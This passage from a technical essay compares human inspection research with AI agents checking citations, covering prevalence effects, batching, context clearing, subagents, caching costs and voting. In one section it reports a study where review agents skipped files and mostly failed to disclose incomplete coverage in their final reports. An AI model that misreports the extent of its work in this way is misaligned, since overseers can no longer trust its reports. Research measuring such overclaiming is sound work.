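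This goal lets inspectors miss a much larger share of the faults when fewer items are faulty. Suppose they aim for 2% of the items they accept to be faulty, and raise almost no false alarms. If 10% of the incoming glass is faulty, they can miss only 18% of the faults and still meet the target. If 4% is faulty, they can miss 49%. An editor who is satisfied once a bibliography seems "clean enough" could behave the same way.

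The glassworks records can't rule out the possibility that faults in better glass were harder to see. A similar problem affects repeated inspection. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors catch fewer defects at each successive stage. If 100 of 1,000 parts are defective and the first inspector removes 80 of them, only about 2% of the parts that reach the second inspector are defective, instead of 10%. But the first inspector missed those 20 defective parts, so their defects are probably harder to find.

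### A stricter criterion or a shorter search

The leading explanation for the low-prevalence effect is that when targets are rare, people give up the search sooner and demand more evidence before calling something a target.

A stricter criterion can be sensible. In signal detection theory, a checker who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should flag an item only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a defective item as from a sound one, where:

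β = (share sound ÷ share defective) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, β is 4 at 20% prevalence and 99 at 1%. For a checker with a d′ of 2.49, like the citation agent in the earlier example, the hit rate that minimizes wrong verdicts is about 75% at 20% prevalence and only 27% at 1%. At 1% prevalence, the stricter criterion misses 73% of the defects but produces only about eight wrong verdicts per 1,000 citations. Keeping the criterion for 20% prevalence would produce about 38, nearly all false alarms.

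In a safety check, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, which lowers the optimal β. If a miss is about 25 times as harmful, β at 1% prevalence is back to 4, and the checker should be no stricter than before. People who become stricter as defects get rarer may therefore be minimising the number of errors when they should be minimising harm.

A shorter search also increases misses. If the inspector in the earlier search model gives up after 6 seconds instead of 10 because flaws are rare, the hit rate drops from 82% to 66%. Habit may contribute as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes people who get so used to answering "absent" that they respond too quickly.

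Hit and false alarm rates don't fully distinguish the two mechanisms, because an incomplete search also raises the calculated criterion, as it did for the agent that skipped citations. But it lowers d′ too, and the meta-analysis found only a small average change in d′. This suggests that shorter searches are not the main cause overall, though they may have some effect.

In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) had people monitor displays continuously, so there were no separate images to give up on. The low prevalence effect still occurred. The researchers attribute it to a higher activation threshold, which is roughly how strongly an item must stand out before it gets attention. Giving up early may still matter in ordinary inspection, where people decide when to leave each item.

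Attention may be a further mechanism. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that adding known targets reduced the effect by guiding people's attention towards those targets' features, without changing the criterion or the number of items people inspected.

An agent could cut its search short by making fewer lookups per citation. After 60 sound citations in a row, it might accept the first search result instead of opening the paper. The trajectory records every tool call, so an experimenter could measure this by comparing lookups per citation between lists with many defects and lists with few.

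### Why feedback matters

In many experiments, participants learn after every item whether they were right, but few inspectors get this feedback at work. In the meta-analysis, the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger with this feedback than without it. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, people are told so often that "absent" was correct that they learn to expect no target.

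Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. When people sort items one at a time along a continuous range and one category becomes rarer, they tend to count more items as belonging to it. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. For example, someone checking citations might start to flag minor formatting errors once fabricated papers become scarce. The effect is less reliable when people search for a target. In tests with road hazards and cancer cells, withholding feedback stopped people from becoming more reluctant to report rare targets, but didn't reliably make them more willing to.

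Feedback can also help inspectors. At the glassworks, faster reports from the examiners raised d′ and halved the percentage of missed faults. According to Embrey, the inspectors adjusted their criterion to the quality of the incoming glass, as the theory recommends, only after the reports became faster. In Embrey's own experiments, people could adjust to a new defect rate between sessions if they had feedback, and within a session if someone warned them.

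An agent checking a bibliography normally gets no feedback on its verdicts, so the experiments without feedback are the better comparison. But its instructions can include a warning.

### What happens when a model knows the prevalence

Hida and colleagues tested such a warning in their August 2026 study of abstract screening. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini judged each of the 6,642 abstracts both alone and in a batch of 20, each time with and without a sentence giving the true share of relevant abstracts in that review. The batches contained the same abstracts in the same order whether or not the prompt included the sentence.

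The table gives the range of flip rates across the five reviews.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| State the prevalence, one abstract per prompt | 0.9–2.3% | 0.5–6.3% |
| State the prevalence, 20 abstracts per prompt | 0% | 0.9–9.3% |
| Batch the abstracts, prevalence not stated | 5.6–26.7% | 1.3–14.0% |
| Batch the abstracts, prevalence stated | 5.1–26.3% | 1.1–11.0% |

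Batching changed far more of Llama's decisions than stating the prevalence did, and usually more of GPT-5 mini's. When the prevalence was not stated, batching changed an average of 16.0% of Llama's decisions per review and 5.7% of GPT-5 mini's. Stating the prevalence did not reliably improve either model's scores.

Adding the sentence to Llama's batches changed none of 6,642 decisions, which is surprising because Xie and Alanwar found that trivial edits to a prompt usually change several percent. Hida and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may get little attention in a long prompt. A software fault that left the sentence out would give the same result, so the test needs repeating before anyone concludes that models ignore such warnings.

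### Does a low share of relevant items make models stricter?

Even if stating a percentage doesn't change a model's answers, the mix of items could, because the model's input includes the other items in the batch. In the review with the fewest relevant abstracts, a batch of 20 contained an average of 0.6 relevant abstracts, and more than half of the batches probably contained none. In the balanced review, where 53% were relevant, the average was 10.6.

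As described earlier, batching made Llama include more abstracts when relevant ones were rare, while GPT-5 mini barely changed in the three reviews where they were rarest. If the models had responded like people in most prevalence experiments, both would have included fewer. Llama's pattern is closer to that of people who get no feedback, who widen a category when its members become rare.

Batching had mixed effects on screening. In the review with 3.5% relevant abstracts, it improved 29 of Llama's decisions and worsened 85, lowering accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. But Llama included a net 16 more of the 71 relevant abstracts, which raised its hit rate by about 23 points, while its false alarm rate rose by less than four. A reviewer who wants to find every relevant study might accept reading 72 extra irrelevant abstracts to gain those 16. An editor who cared equally about both errors would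 prefer the decisions made without batching.

In the balanced review, batching increased misses for both models. This is the opposite of what the low-prevalence effect predicts, but the result is from a single review of 300 abstracts, and the five reviews differed in topic and inclusion rules as well as prevalence. Even when the models checked one abstract at a time and couldn't see the mix of relevant and irrelevant abstracts, Llama found 93% of the relevant abstracts in one review and GPT-5 mini found 37%. A review's subject and the choice of model can therefore make a large difference to how many relevant abstracts are found, without any effect of prevalence.

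A better test could use the same data to compare decisions across batches within the review where 10.5% of abstracts were relevant. Random batches of 20 from that review contain about two relevant abstracts on average, but some contain none and others contain five. The topic and rules would stay the same while the number of relevant abstracts varied by chance.

### Rare failures in a long run of successes

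Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, varied how often a tool failed but did not measure whether models detected the failures. Three small open-weight models repeatedly called the tool, which failed at one of eight rates from 20% to 0.01%. Mao recorded how many words the models used to explain a failure and how confident they said they were, but a model can explain at length a failure it was told about and still overlook one that nobody mentioned.

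When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations averaged 28 words at a 5% failure rate and 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. The trend across failure rates was not statistically significant, and the fitted model explained less than 1% of the variation. The closest measure of detection was a keyword scan of the explanations for any mention of a failure. The share that mentioned one fell from almost 90% at the two highest failure rates to 42% at 0.1%, then rose to 75% at the two lowest.

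At the lowest failure rates, the agents also had less real experience than the rates imply. Each run had at most 50 tool calls, so at a 0.1% failure rate there was a 95% chance of no failure. None of the 90 runs at the three lowest rates produced one. Mao then ran new sessions with one guaranteed failure each. Before the failure came a note describing a streak of up to 10,000 successes, along with a block of ready-made successful calls. Only these sessions supplied data for the three lowest rates, while the data for higher rates all came from the original runs, so the effect of rarity is hard to separate from that of the new setup.

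Neither study shows whether a model misses more defects when the other items in its context are sound. Xie and Alanwar's edits give a reason to expect that earlier verdicts have some effect, but they don't show whether a run of "sound" verdicts would make a model more or less likely to flag the next item.

A direct test could place the same defective citation at position 50 in two lists of 100. The other 99 citations would all be sound in one list (1% prevalence), and 19 of them would be defective in the other (20% prevalence). The experimenter would score only the 50th verdict, then repeat the test with sound citations in that position to measure false alarms. Because length and position would be identical, a difference in the hit rate would come from the mix of items. Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 67% would take nearly 180 defective citations, or about 18,000 citations at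 1% prevalence. A model would need to process 1.8 million input tokens at 100 tokens per citation, and a person would need 300 hours at one minute per citation.

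## Smaller batches, breaks and fresh contexts

Factories, airports and hospitals protect long inspections with rest breaks, job rotation and limits on session length. The case for borrowing these remedies for AI agents usually runs as follows:

1. Human inspectors catch fewer defects as they go on.
2. A remedy such as a rest break works by acting on the cause of that decline.
3. Agents also become less accurate as they go on.
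4. So the remedy should work for agents too.

The third premise is only sometimes true, since some models show no decline over a batch. But even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a remedy for one cause of decline may do nothing for another. The argument also needs the premise that agents decline for the same reason as people, or at least for a reason that the remedy also affects.

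Rest breaks fail this test. If an agent has checked 100 citations in one session and the program running it waits an hour before sending the next, the model receives exactly the same text as it would have without the pause. Its weights haven't changed either, so the pause can't help. Deleting the first 100 checks from the session might help, but people can't do anything equivalent, so experiments on rested inspectors aren't evidence for or against it. The table applies the same test to the other remedies.

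| Human remedy | What it probably changes in a person | Nearest counterpart for an agent | What the counterpart changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest break | Attention or mental resources | Clear or summarise the history | The text the model draws on |
| Job rotation | Demands on one kind of attention | Hand the next items to a new session | The text the model draws on |
| Shorter session | Time on task | Fewer items per prompt or session | The number of neighbours and earlier verdicts |
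| Self-pacing | Time to search each item | More lookups or reasoning per item | How much evidence the model collects |

The remedy and its counterpart clearly act on the same cause only in the last row. There, a person with too little time and an agent with too few lookups both miss defects because they haven't looked.

### Breaks, rotation and pace for people

Purswell and Hoag's *Strategies for Improving Visual Inspection Performance* gives error rates from one of Mackworth's two-hour experiments. People made errors on 15.7% of signals in the first half-hour, then 25.8%, 26.8% and 28.0% in the next three. Among factory inspectors checking metal parts, error rates ranged from 5.3% to 12.0% within two hours. Drawing on Mackworth and on a 1959 experiment that compared inspectors with and without breaks, Purswell and Hoag conclude that a break after every 30 minutes can eliminate the decline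 in accuracy. They write that five minutes is enough, and that inspectors can do something other than rest if it relieves the demands of inspecting.

Later work suggests that what people do during a break matters. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, had 266 students watch small ovals flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds and press a key when one appeared slightly farther from the centre than usual. After just under two minutes, some students rested for about the same length of time, some carried on, and some switched to spotting the letter O among Ds and backwards Ds. Everyone then returned to the ovals. The table shows sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

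| During the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Letter task | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
| Same task | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

Switching to the letter task is like moving an inspector to a similar station. Students who did it lost as much sensitivity as those who never stopped, although their responses slowed less. A second experiment with 521 students added two memory tasks. Performance was again best after rest and worst without an interruption, and the other activities gave mixed results. Rotation therefore seems to help only if the new job makes different demands. But the first experiment took less than five minutes, so it can't show how much rotation would help over a shift.

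The evidence that very short interruptions help is weaker. Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, asked people to remember some digits while they did a vigilance task. People who recalled the digits only at the end got steeply worse at the task, but those who briefly switched to the digits along the way did not. Ariga and Lleras argued that people lose focus on a goal they pursue for too long, and that dropping it briefly restores that focus. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested this idea with 498 people. Sensitivity fell equally with or without brief switches, and the statistical analysis favoured the switches having no effect.

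Breaks can keep accuracy up, but they leave less time for inspection. Purswell and Hoag compare two schedules for an eight-hour shift in which an inspector checks 12 parts a minute. Under the usual schedule, the inspector works for 450 minutes, catching 85% of defects in the first half-hour after each break and 60% the rest of the time. With five minutes off after every 30 minutes of work, the inspector works for 395 minutes and catches 85% of defects throughout.

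When detection is lower, the inspector has to sample more parts to judge a lot equally well, 415 instead of 293. The inspector therefore gets through 14.5 lots per shift on the usual schedule and 16.2 with frequent breaks. Breaks increase the number of lots judged per shift only if detection would otherwise fall below 71%. The mammography experts, whose detection barely changed over a session, would lose reading time to breaks and gain little.

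Limiting session length is no more certain to help. Longer sessions did no measurable harm in the airport study, but the screeners could stop when they liked, so the result reflects self-pacing as much as session length. The evidence that people need enough time per item is firmer. In an experiment by Purswell, Hoag and a colleague, inspectors did significantly worse when a moving item was visible for a quarter of a second, but not when it was visible for half a second. For simple tasks, then, extra time helps up to a point that inspectors may reach quickly.

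### Fewer items per prompt

A smaller batch is the closest counterpart to a shorter session. It helps most where large batches clearly hurt performance, as they did when GPT-5 mini screened 400 abstracts at once. It helps much less with models that handle 100 items well.

Smaller batches are also a weak way to stop items from influencing one another. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, batches of five still changed 9% to 16% of the decisions made when items were checked alone, only about a quarter to a third fewer than batches of fifty. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from checking an item alongside any others, rather than from the length of the list.

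Checking one item per call removes that influence entirely. People who run their own models can get the same result within a single prompt by using an attention mask, which controls what earlier text the model can use for each part of its output. If the mask limits each verdict to the instructions and the item being checked, and nothing in the input marks that item's place in the list, the other items can't affect the verdict.

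Checking each item in a separate call makes the verdicts independent, but they can still be wrong. Xie and Alanwar compared each single-item decision with the majority of fifteen batched ones. Where the two disagreed, the batched majority matched the human label more often than the single-item decision did in four of the ten combinations of model and task. Switching to separate calls is therefore likely to change which mistakes an editor sees, but it may not reduce their number.

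In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge texts such as learner essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, either one criterion at a time or against a whole rubric at once. Accuracy differed significantly in only 4 of 27 comparisons. On long coding trajectories, however, Peng and colleagues measured large losses with three or more criteria per call, and they recommend smaller batches or single-criterion calls when the budget allows. Separate calls seem to matter most when each criterion requires its own search through a long record.

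### Clearing or summarising the history

The program running an agent can remove old text from the context while the agent works through its list. Sinha and colleagues tried this on their running-sum task by keeping only the most recent turns. The smaller this window was, the longer Gemma 3 12B kept the sum right. This addresses the cause they had identified, because a model can't imitate mistakes it no longer sees. It works on this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. Most citation checks need even less, so the window could shrink to the current citation, which amounts to making a separate call for each one.

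In another test, the history stayed in place, and the model had to verify its previous total before adding each new number, recalculating the whole sum if necessary. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Asking an agent at citation 150 to review its first 149 verdicts would similarly lengthen the history that may be lowering its accuracy.

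Summaries are a compromise between keeping the history and deleting it, but they lose information. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took long runs in which an agent had succeeded, replaced the history with a summary partway through, and had a model finish the task. Claude Opus 5, the best model, succeeded in 68.5% of cases, and the average was 56.7%. Some of the failures may be due to chance, because an agent that succeeds once won't always succeed again, even with its full history. Coding agents could recover some of their progress from the files they had already changed, whereas search agents had most of their evidence only in the context. A citation agent would therefore be safer if it wrote each verdict and its evidence to a file before clearing the history.

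The timing of summaries also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two common rules. Under the first, the agent summarises only when its context is almost full, by which time outdated or wrong text has been affecting its work for many steps. Under the second, it summarises at fixed intervals, which may interrupt a subtask and erase something it still needs. When an agent is checking a list, an obvious safe point to summarise is just after it records a verdict.

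Starting a fresh session can help less than the idea of "context rot" suggests. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), researchers let an agent build software for 8 to 12 hours, then either resumed its session or gave the same code to a series of new sessions. The new sessions made faster progress at first, but the resumed ones mostly caught up, except with GPT-6.1 Sol on one project. Neither group had to start over, because the code preserved the earlier work.

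Resets also don't fix faults that lie outside the agent's history. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude analyse 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, using a new instance for each run. Claude judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Nobody reran the tasks to confirm these judgments, but the same problem can easily arise in checking. If the instructions say to flag a citation only when no database lists the paper, the agent will pass citations that give the wrong authors for a real paper in every fresh context.

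### Delegating items to subagents

A main agent can also give the work to subagents, which are new model sessions that it starts with their own instructions. The main agent normally sees only the report from each subagent. If every citation gets its own subagent and each one starts fresh, no check contains the lookups or verdicts from another. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent starts fresh, but a "forked" one inherits the entire history.

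*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of delegation in review work. Six Claude and GPT models reviewed collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a set of mathematical proofs. The agent had to give substantial parts of the review to subagents in half of the 1,200 runs, and had to do everything itself in the rest.

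| | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files from which the agents read at least one line | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |

The agents that skipped files had stopped looking, as some of the FAA's inspectors did, even though all the files fitted into each model's context window. In a separate set of runs where agents could choose whether to delegate, they reported 83.2% of planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. If these two rates held with or without delegation, and agents read the lines containing defects as often as any others, requiring subagents would raise the hit rate from about 56% to 73%.

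The subagents each handled a portion of the files, so the experiment doesn't test one subagent per item. It also doesn't show that a fresh context caused the improvement, because delegation also increases the total effort spent on the review. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* suggests that effort is the more likely cause. A single agent achieved most of the gain from subagents when given one extra sentence telling it to check its work more. An editor could try that sentence before building a more complicated system.

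When a review was still incomplete despite delegation, the agent didn't disclose the gap in its final report in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A program that counts the citations the agents looked up is a better guide to coverage than the agent's own summary.

Two other experiments suggest that models can handle very long lists using short contexts. Both used Oolong, a benchmark in which models classify or count many entries in a long text. In one, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model to read a document in pieces and pass subtasks to fresh copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. On documents of more than 40,000 tokens, it did as well as GPT-5.4 with a million-token context. The training probably contributed to this result along with the fresh contexts.

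The other experiment, *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), used subagents on texts of up to 4 million tokens. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores stayed above 86% up to 524,000 tokens and above 76% at every length, with no steady decline. A system without this kind of delegation averaged 71.75%. Each length had only 14 to 16 questions. Most answers summarised many entries, so the scores don't measure accuracy per item.

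Evidence from other kinds of work is similar but less relevant to checking. In *PARSER* (2026), subagents answered questions about short chunks of a document, and performance dropped notably when a single subagent had to read the whole document. In *RobotUse* (2026), a robot-control system succeeded on 45.0% of tasks with subagents and 40.8% without them, but that difference of five out of 120 attempts could easily be chance.

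### What separate calls cost

The usual objection to separate calls is the price of sending the same instructions hundreds of times. Providers reduce that price by caching, which means storing text that many requests share and charging less when a later request reuses it. Xie and Alanwar give formulas for the input cost per item, where S is the length of the shared instructions, L the length of an item, k the number of items in a batch, and c the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal price.

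The table gives the cost in full-price tokens, assuming that the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each citation takes 200, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price.

| Layout | Formula | Cost per citation | Cost for 200 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls, no cache | S + L | 2,200 | 440,000 |
| Separate calls, cached instructions | cS + L | 400 | 80,000 |
| Batches of 5, no cache | S/k + L | 600 | 120,000 |
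| Batches of 25, no cache | S/k + L | 280 | 56,000 |
| Batches of 25, cached instructions | cS/k + L | 208 | 41,600 |

Caching cuts the cost of separate calls by more than 80%. Cached separate calls cost less than uncached batches of fewer than ten items, but nearly twice as much as cached batches of 25.

To get these savings, all the shared text, including the request for a verdict, has to come before the citation. Providers also cache only text above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. With a minimum of 4,096, the 2,000-token instructions would be too short to cache, and each call would be billed at full price for all 2,200 tokens. People who run their own models can reuse text of any length with almost no extra work, so a separate call needs little more computation than the 200-token citation alone would.

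The formulas leave out the initial cost of storing the text and the cost of the model's output. Output can add more to the total than the instructions do, because a model that receives one item at a time may write a new explanation for each. For GPT-5.6 Luna, Rao and Callison-Burch found that judging one criterion per call cost 1.82 times as much as judging the whole rubric with caching, and 2.36 times as much without it. Most of the extra cost came from output.

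When several criteria apply to one long record, the record can be cached. For example, five criteria could be checked against a trajectory of 49,400 tokens in separate calls. If the trajectory comes first in the prompt, it would be billed at full price in the first call and at a tenth of that price in the other four, which is equivalent to about 69,000 tokens at full price. That is 1.4 times the cost of one call with all five criteria, compared with five times without caching.

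One long session is often the most expensive way to arrange the work. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains that every call in a session rereads the history of earlier subtasks, even those unrelated to the current one. If the citation agent checked all 200 citations in one session, with the history cached at a tenth of the price, each citation would cost as much as about 2,390 full-price input tokens on average. That is six times the cost of cached separate calls, before counting search results.

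Subagents don't always reduce token use, though. The robot system used nearly five times as many tokens without them, because a single agent had to keep rereading its history. But *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) describes subagents using more tokens in total to keep each context short. Starting a subagent adds overhead, so it saves the most tokens when it avoids rereading a long history.

### What separate calls lose

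Some defects can be found only by comparing items. If a bibliography lists the same paper twice, each entry can be correct by itself. If a report gives a trial 400 patients in one claim and 450 in another, both claims may look plausible to agents that see only one of them. Finding many of the defects in Smyth and colleagues' experiment also required evidence from several files, so subagents that each saw only some of those files could miss them.

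Missing context can cause false alarms too. *Jas* (2026) describes a software project whose developer found that subagents repeatedly flagged correct code as faulty because they couldn't see the surrounding code that justified it. This is only one project, but an agent checking a single citation could similarly flag an abbreviation that is explained elsewhere in the bibliography.

Comparing separate items can also improve the judgment of each, and this may have helped the two models that found more of the relevant abstracts in batches. In Xie and Alanwar's harm task, the four larger models ranked comments more accurately in batches, with AUROC rising by 0.011 to 0.057. When they saw comments one at a time, they gave many the same rating, so those comments couldn't be ranked against each other.

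An editor can recover some comparisons between items without putting every check back into one context. A program can find exact duplicates by comparing identifiers. To find near-duplicates, one extra call could list only each paper's authors, title and year, which would take about 8,000 tokens for 200 papers at 40 tokens each. Contradictions between claims are harder to find this way, because the agent needs to see enough of each claim to notice the conflict. Grouping claims about the same trial or event into one prompt would keep the useful comparisons and leave out most of the unrelated claims.

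## Second checks, reordering and seeded defects

Checking each citation in a fresh context stops the citations from affecting one another, but the agent will still miss some defective ones. Factories, hospitals and airports often have a second person check the work. Some also mix known defects in with the real work, to test inspectors or keep them alert. Both methods have counterparts for AI agents.

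### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each catch 80% of defects and flag 5% of sound items. If their errors are independent, both miss a given defect 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If either checker can reject an item, the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, because a sound item must pass both checks. The table compares ways of combining verdicts on the list of 200 citations, 10 of which are defective.

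| Who can reject a citation | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Defects passed (of 10) | Sound citations flagged (of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 5% | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| Either of two | 4% | 9.75% | 0.4 | 18.5 |
| Only both together | 36% | 0.25% | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Two, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.4 |

BreastScreen Victoria, an Australian screening programme, uses a third radiologist to settle disagreements between the first two, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. If a third checker did the same in the example, it would see only about 21 of the 200 citations. Compared with a single checker, misses would halve and false alarms would fall by more than 80%.

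A second check helps less when both checkers miss the same defects. Suppose neither checker can recognise 10% of defects, and each misses 11% of the rest. Each still misses about 20% overall, but together they miss about 11%, instead of the 4% expected if their misses were independent. Adding more checkers of the same kind cannot bring the miss rate below 10%.

The evidence is mixed on whether a second searcher catches what the first one missed. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues on searching for rare targets, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. But Becker and colleagues cite another study in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect. *Errors in visual search* found that people missed clearly visible targets almost at random but missed many of the harder ones consistently. This suggests that a second inspector, or the same one looking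 again, should catch many overlooked obvious defects but fewer of the subtle ones. See's partial recheck of weapon parts had a further weakness, because it skipped every part that the first inspector had passed with confidence.

### Asking the same model again

The simplest second check for an agent is to send the same request several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and take the majority verdict. Peng and colleagues tested this on the criteria for research reports and coding trajectories. Accuracy improved on both, more so on the coding trajectories, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. Repeated votes average out random errors but don't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

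Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found no measurable gain from taking the majority of three votes. A 14-billion-parameter model looked for planted faults in the records of a simulated customer-support agent. It caught 86% of them in a single pass and 84% by majority vote, which took three times as long. Most of the misses involved replies containing an invented promise, a fault the majority vote missed in 42 of 50 cases. In 32 of those 42, none of the three votes flagged the fault, so no voting rule could have caught it.

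Flagging a record when any one of the three votes flagged it would have raised the hit rate on invented promises from 16% to 36%. The false alarm rate would have risen only from 1% to 2%, but that matters when faults are rare. If 5% of records were faulty, the share of flags that were false would rise from 18% to 30%.

### Asking a different model

Different models tend to make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that they overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories.

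An overlap of 20.6% is low, but probably still well above what independent errors would produce. Judging from their balanced accuracy, the three models were wrong on about 13% of the coding criteria. If two such models made independent errors, both would be wrong on 1.7% of criteria. With the 20.6% overlap, both are wrong on about 4.4%, assuming overlap means the share of the two models' combined errors that both made.

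A second model is still useful because its disagreements with the first show which verdicts to recheck. In this example, the two models disagree on about 17% of criteria. Each verdict is yes or no, so exactly one model is wrong in each disagreement. A person who settled all of these disagreements correctly would reduce the error rate from 13% to 4.4%.

The models also differ in strictness. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was among the more permissive models and Claude was the strict one. If either model can reject an item, many of the false alarms will therefore come from whichever model is stricter on that task.

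A second checker can also help by using evidence that the first one ignored. Claude analysed 95 failed agent runs for Wang and colleagues. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on that evidence in only seven. Claude judged that an independent checker who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs, and that checking the agents' beliefs against their environment, for example by reopening a file, could have caught it in 41. Nobody reran the tasks with these checks. For citations, the second agent could similarly search a database itself instead of reading the first agent's summary.

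### Voting over different orders

In the English mammography trial, reversing the second expert's reading order to offset fatigue made no measurable difference. The purpose of reordering a batch for a model is instead to vary the text and verdicts that come before each item.

To improve batched answers, Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (*BatchPrompt*, 2024) put a batch of questions into one prompt, shuffled them, asked again, and took the majority answer to each question. The table shows accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions about short passages.

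| Model and batch size | One order | Majority of nine orders | One question per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 16 questions | 89.1% | 89.7% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4, 32 questions | 87.8% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4, 64 questions | 72.8% | 86.3% | 90.6% |
| GPT-3.5, 16 questions | 77.5% | 81.3% | 86.8% |
| GPT-3.5, 32 questions | 70.0% | 77.8% | 86.8% |

Voting recovered much of the accuracy lost to batching, but GPT-3.5 was still much less accurate than when it answered questions one at a time. With 320 questions, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

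Lin and colleagues explain that voting works best when the model is already accurate, because wrong answers accumulate too. If a model gets an item right in 70% of orders and the orders are independent, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. If it gets the item right in only 40% of orders, voting lowers its accuracy on that item to 27%.

Nine votes can also use more input tokens than separate prompts would. To use fewer, Lin and colleagues had the model mark each answer as confident or not. They dropped a question once the model had given the same answer twice in a row and marked it confident both times. About 80% of the questions needed only two rounds, and the hard ones that remained were in smaller batches.

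### What voting leaves behind

Xie and Alanwar measured how much such voting reduces the batch's effect on verdicts. They put the same items into two different sets of random batches, judged every batch in nine orders, and compared the majority verdicts between the two sets. On the harm and grading tasks, 71% to 76% of the original flips remained after voting over three orders, 60% to 69% after five, and 52% to 60% after nine.

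Majority voting across different orders leaves some flips, partly because an item keeps the same neighbours in every order and partly because the vote ignores how close each decision was. In Xie and Alanwar's threshold model, nine votes would still leave 42% to 45% of the flips even if an item's neighbours made no difference.

Xie and Alanwar also varied each item's neighbours by taking a majority vote over fifteen different random batches. The majority verdict disagreed with the single-item verdict on 8.4% to 17.8% of items, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for a single batch, so fifteen times the work removed only about a fifth of the disagreement. Most of what remained was a consistent difference between how a model judges an item alone and how it judges it in a batch, which more votes can't average out.

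A verdict that differs from the single-item verdict may still be correct. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) compared verdicts with known relevance labels. They asked three models to score passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, then averaged up to fifteen scores for each passage. Averaging improved batched judgments more than single-item ones. On a set of legal searches, it raised GPT-4o's score for ranking the ten best results from 44.9% to 46.8% when the model judged passages one at a time, and from 43.8% to 51.3% with the best batched method.

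They suggest that the model's judgments vary more when the batches differ, which makes averaging them more useful. Repeating an identical single-item prompt mostly produces the same judgment.

GPT-4o did much worse with very large batches. The table shows how well it separated relevant from irrelevant passages when each legal query had 90 candidates, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is larger when relevant passages get higher scores than irrelevant ones.

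| Passages per call | One score each | Fifteen scores averaged | Calls per query for fifteen scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 29% | 1,350 |
| 30, reshuffled | 20% | 36% | 45 |
| 90, reshuffled | 14% | 29% | 15 |

In batches of 90, the models could barely tell relevant from irrelevant passages towards the end of the list, and GPT-4o also did badly in the middle. Each passage appeared in fifteen random orders, so harder passages at the end can't explain this. In batches of 30, the models did about equally well throughout the list. All three models are several generations old, so newer ones may handle 90 passages better.

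Some of the gain from voting may also come from finer scores. A single call can give a passage only one of four scores, so many passages tie. The average of fifteen calls can take 46 values. Finer scores help in ranking search results, but they help less when an editor only needs to know whether a citation is sound.

### Seeded defects for people

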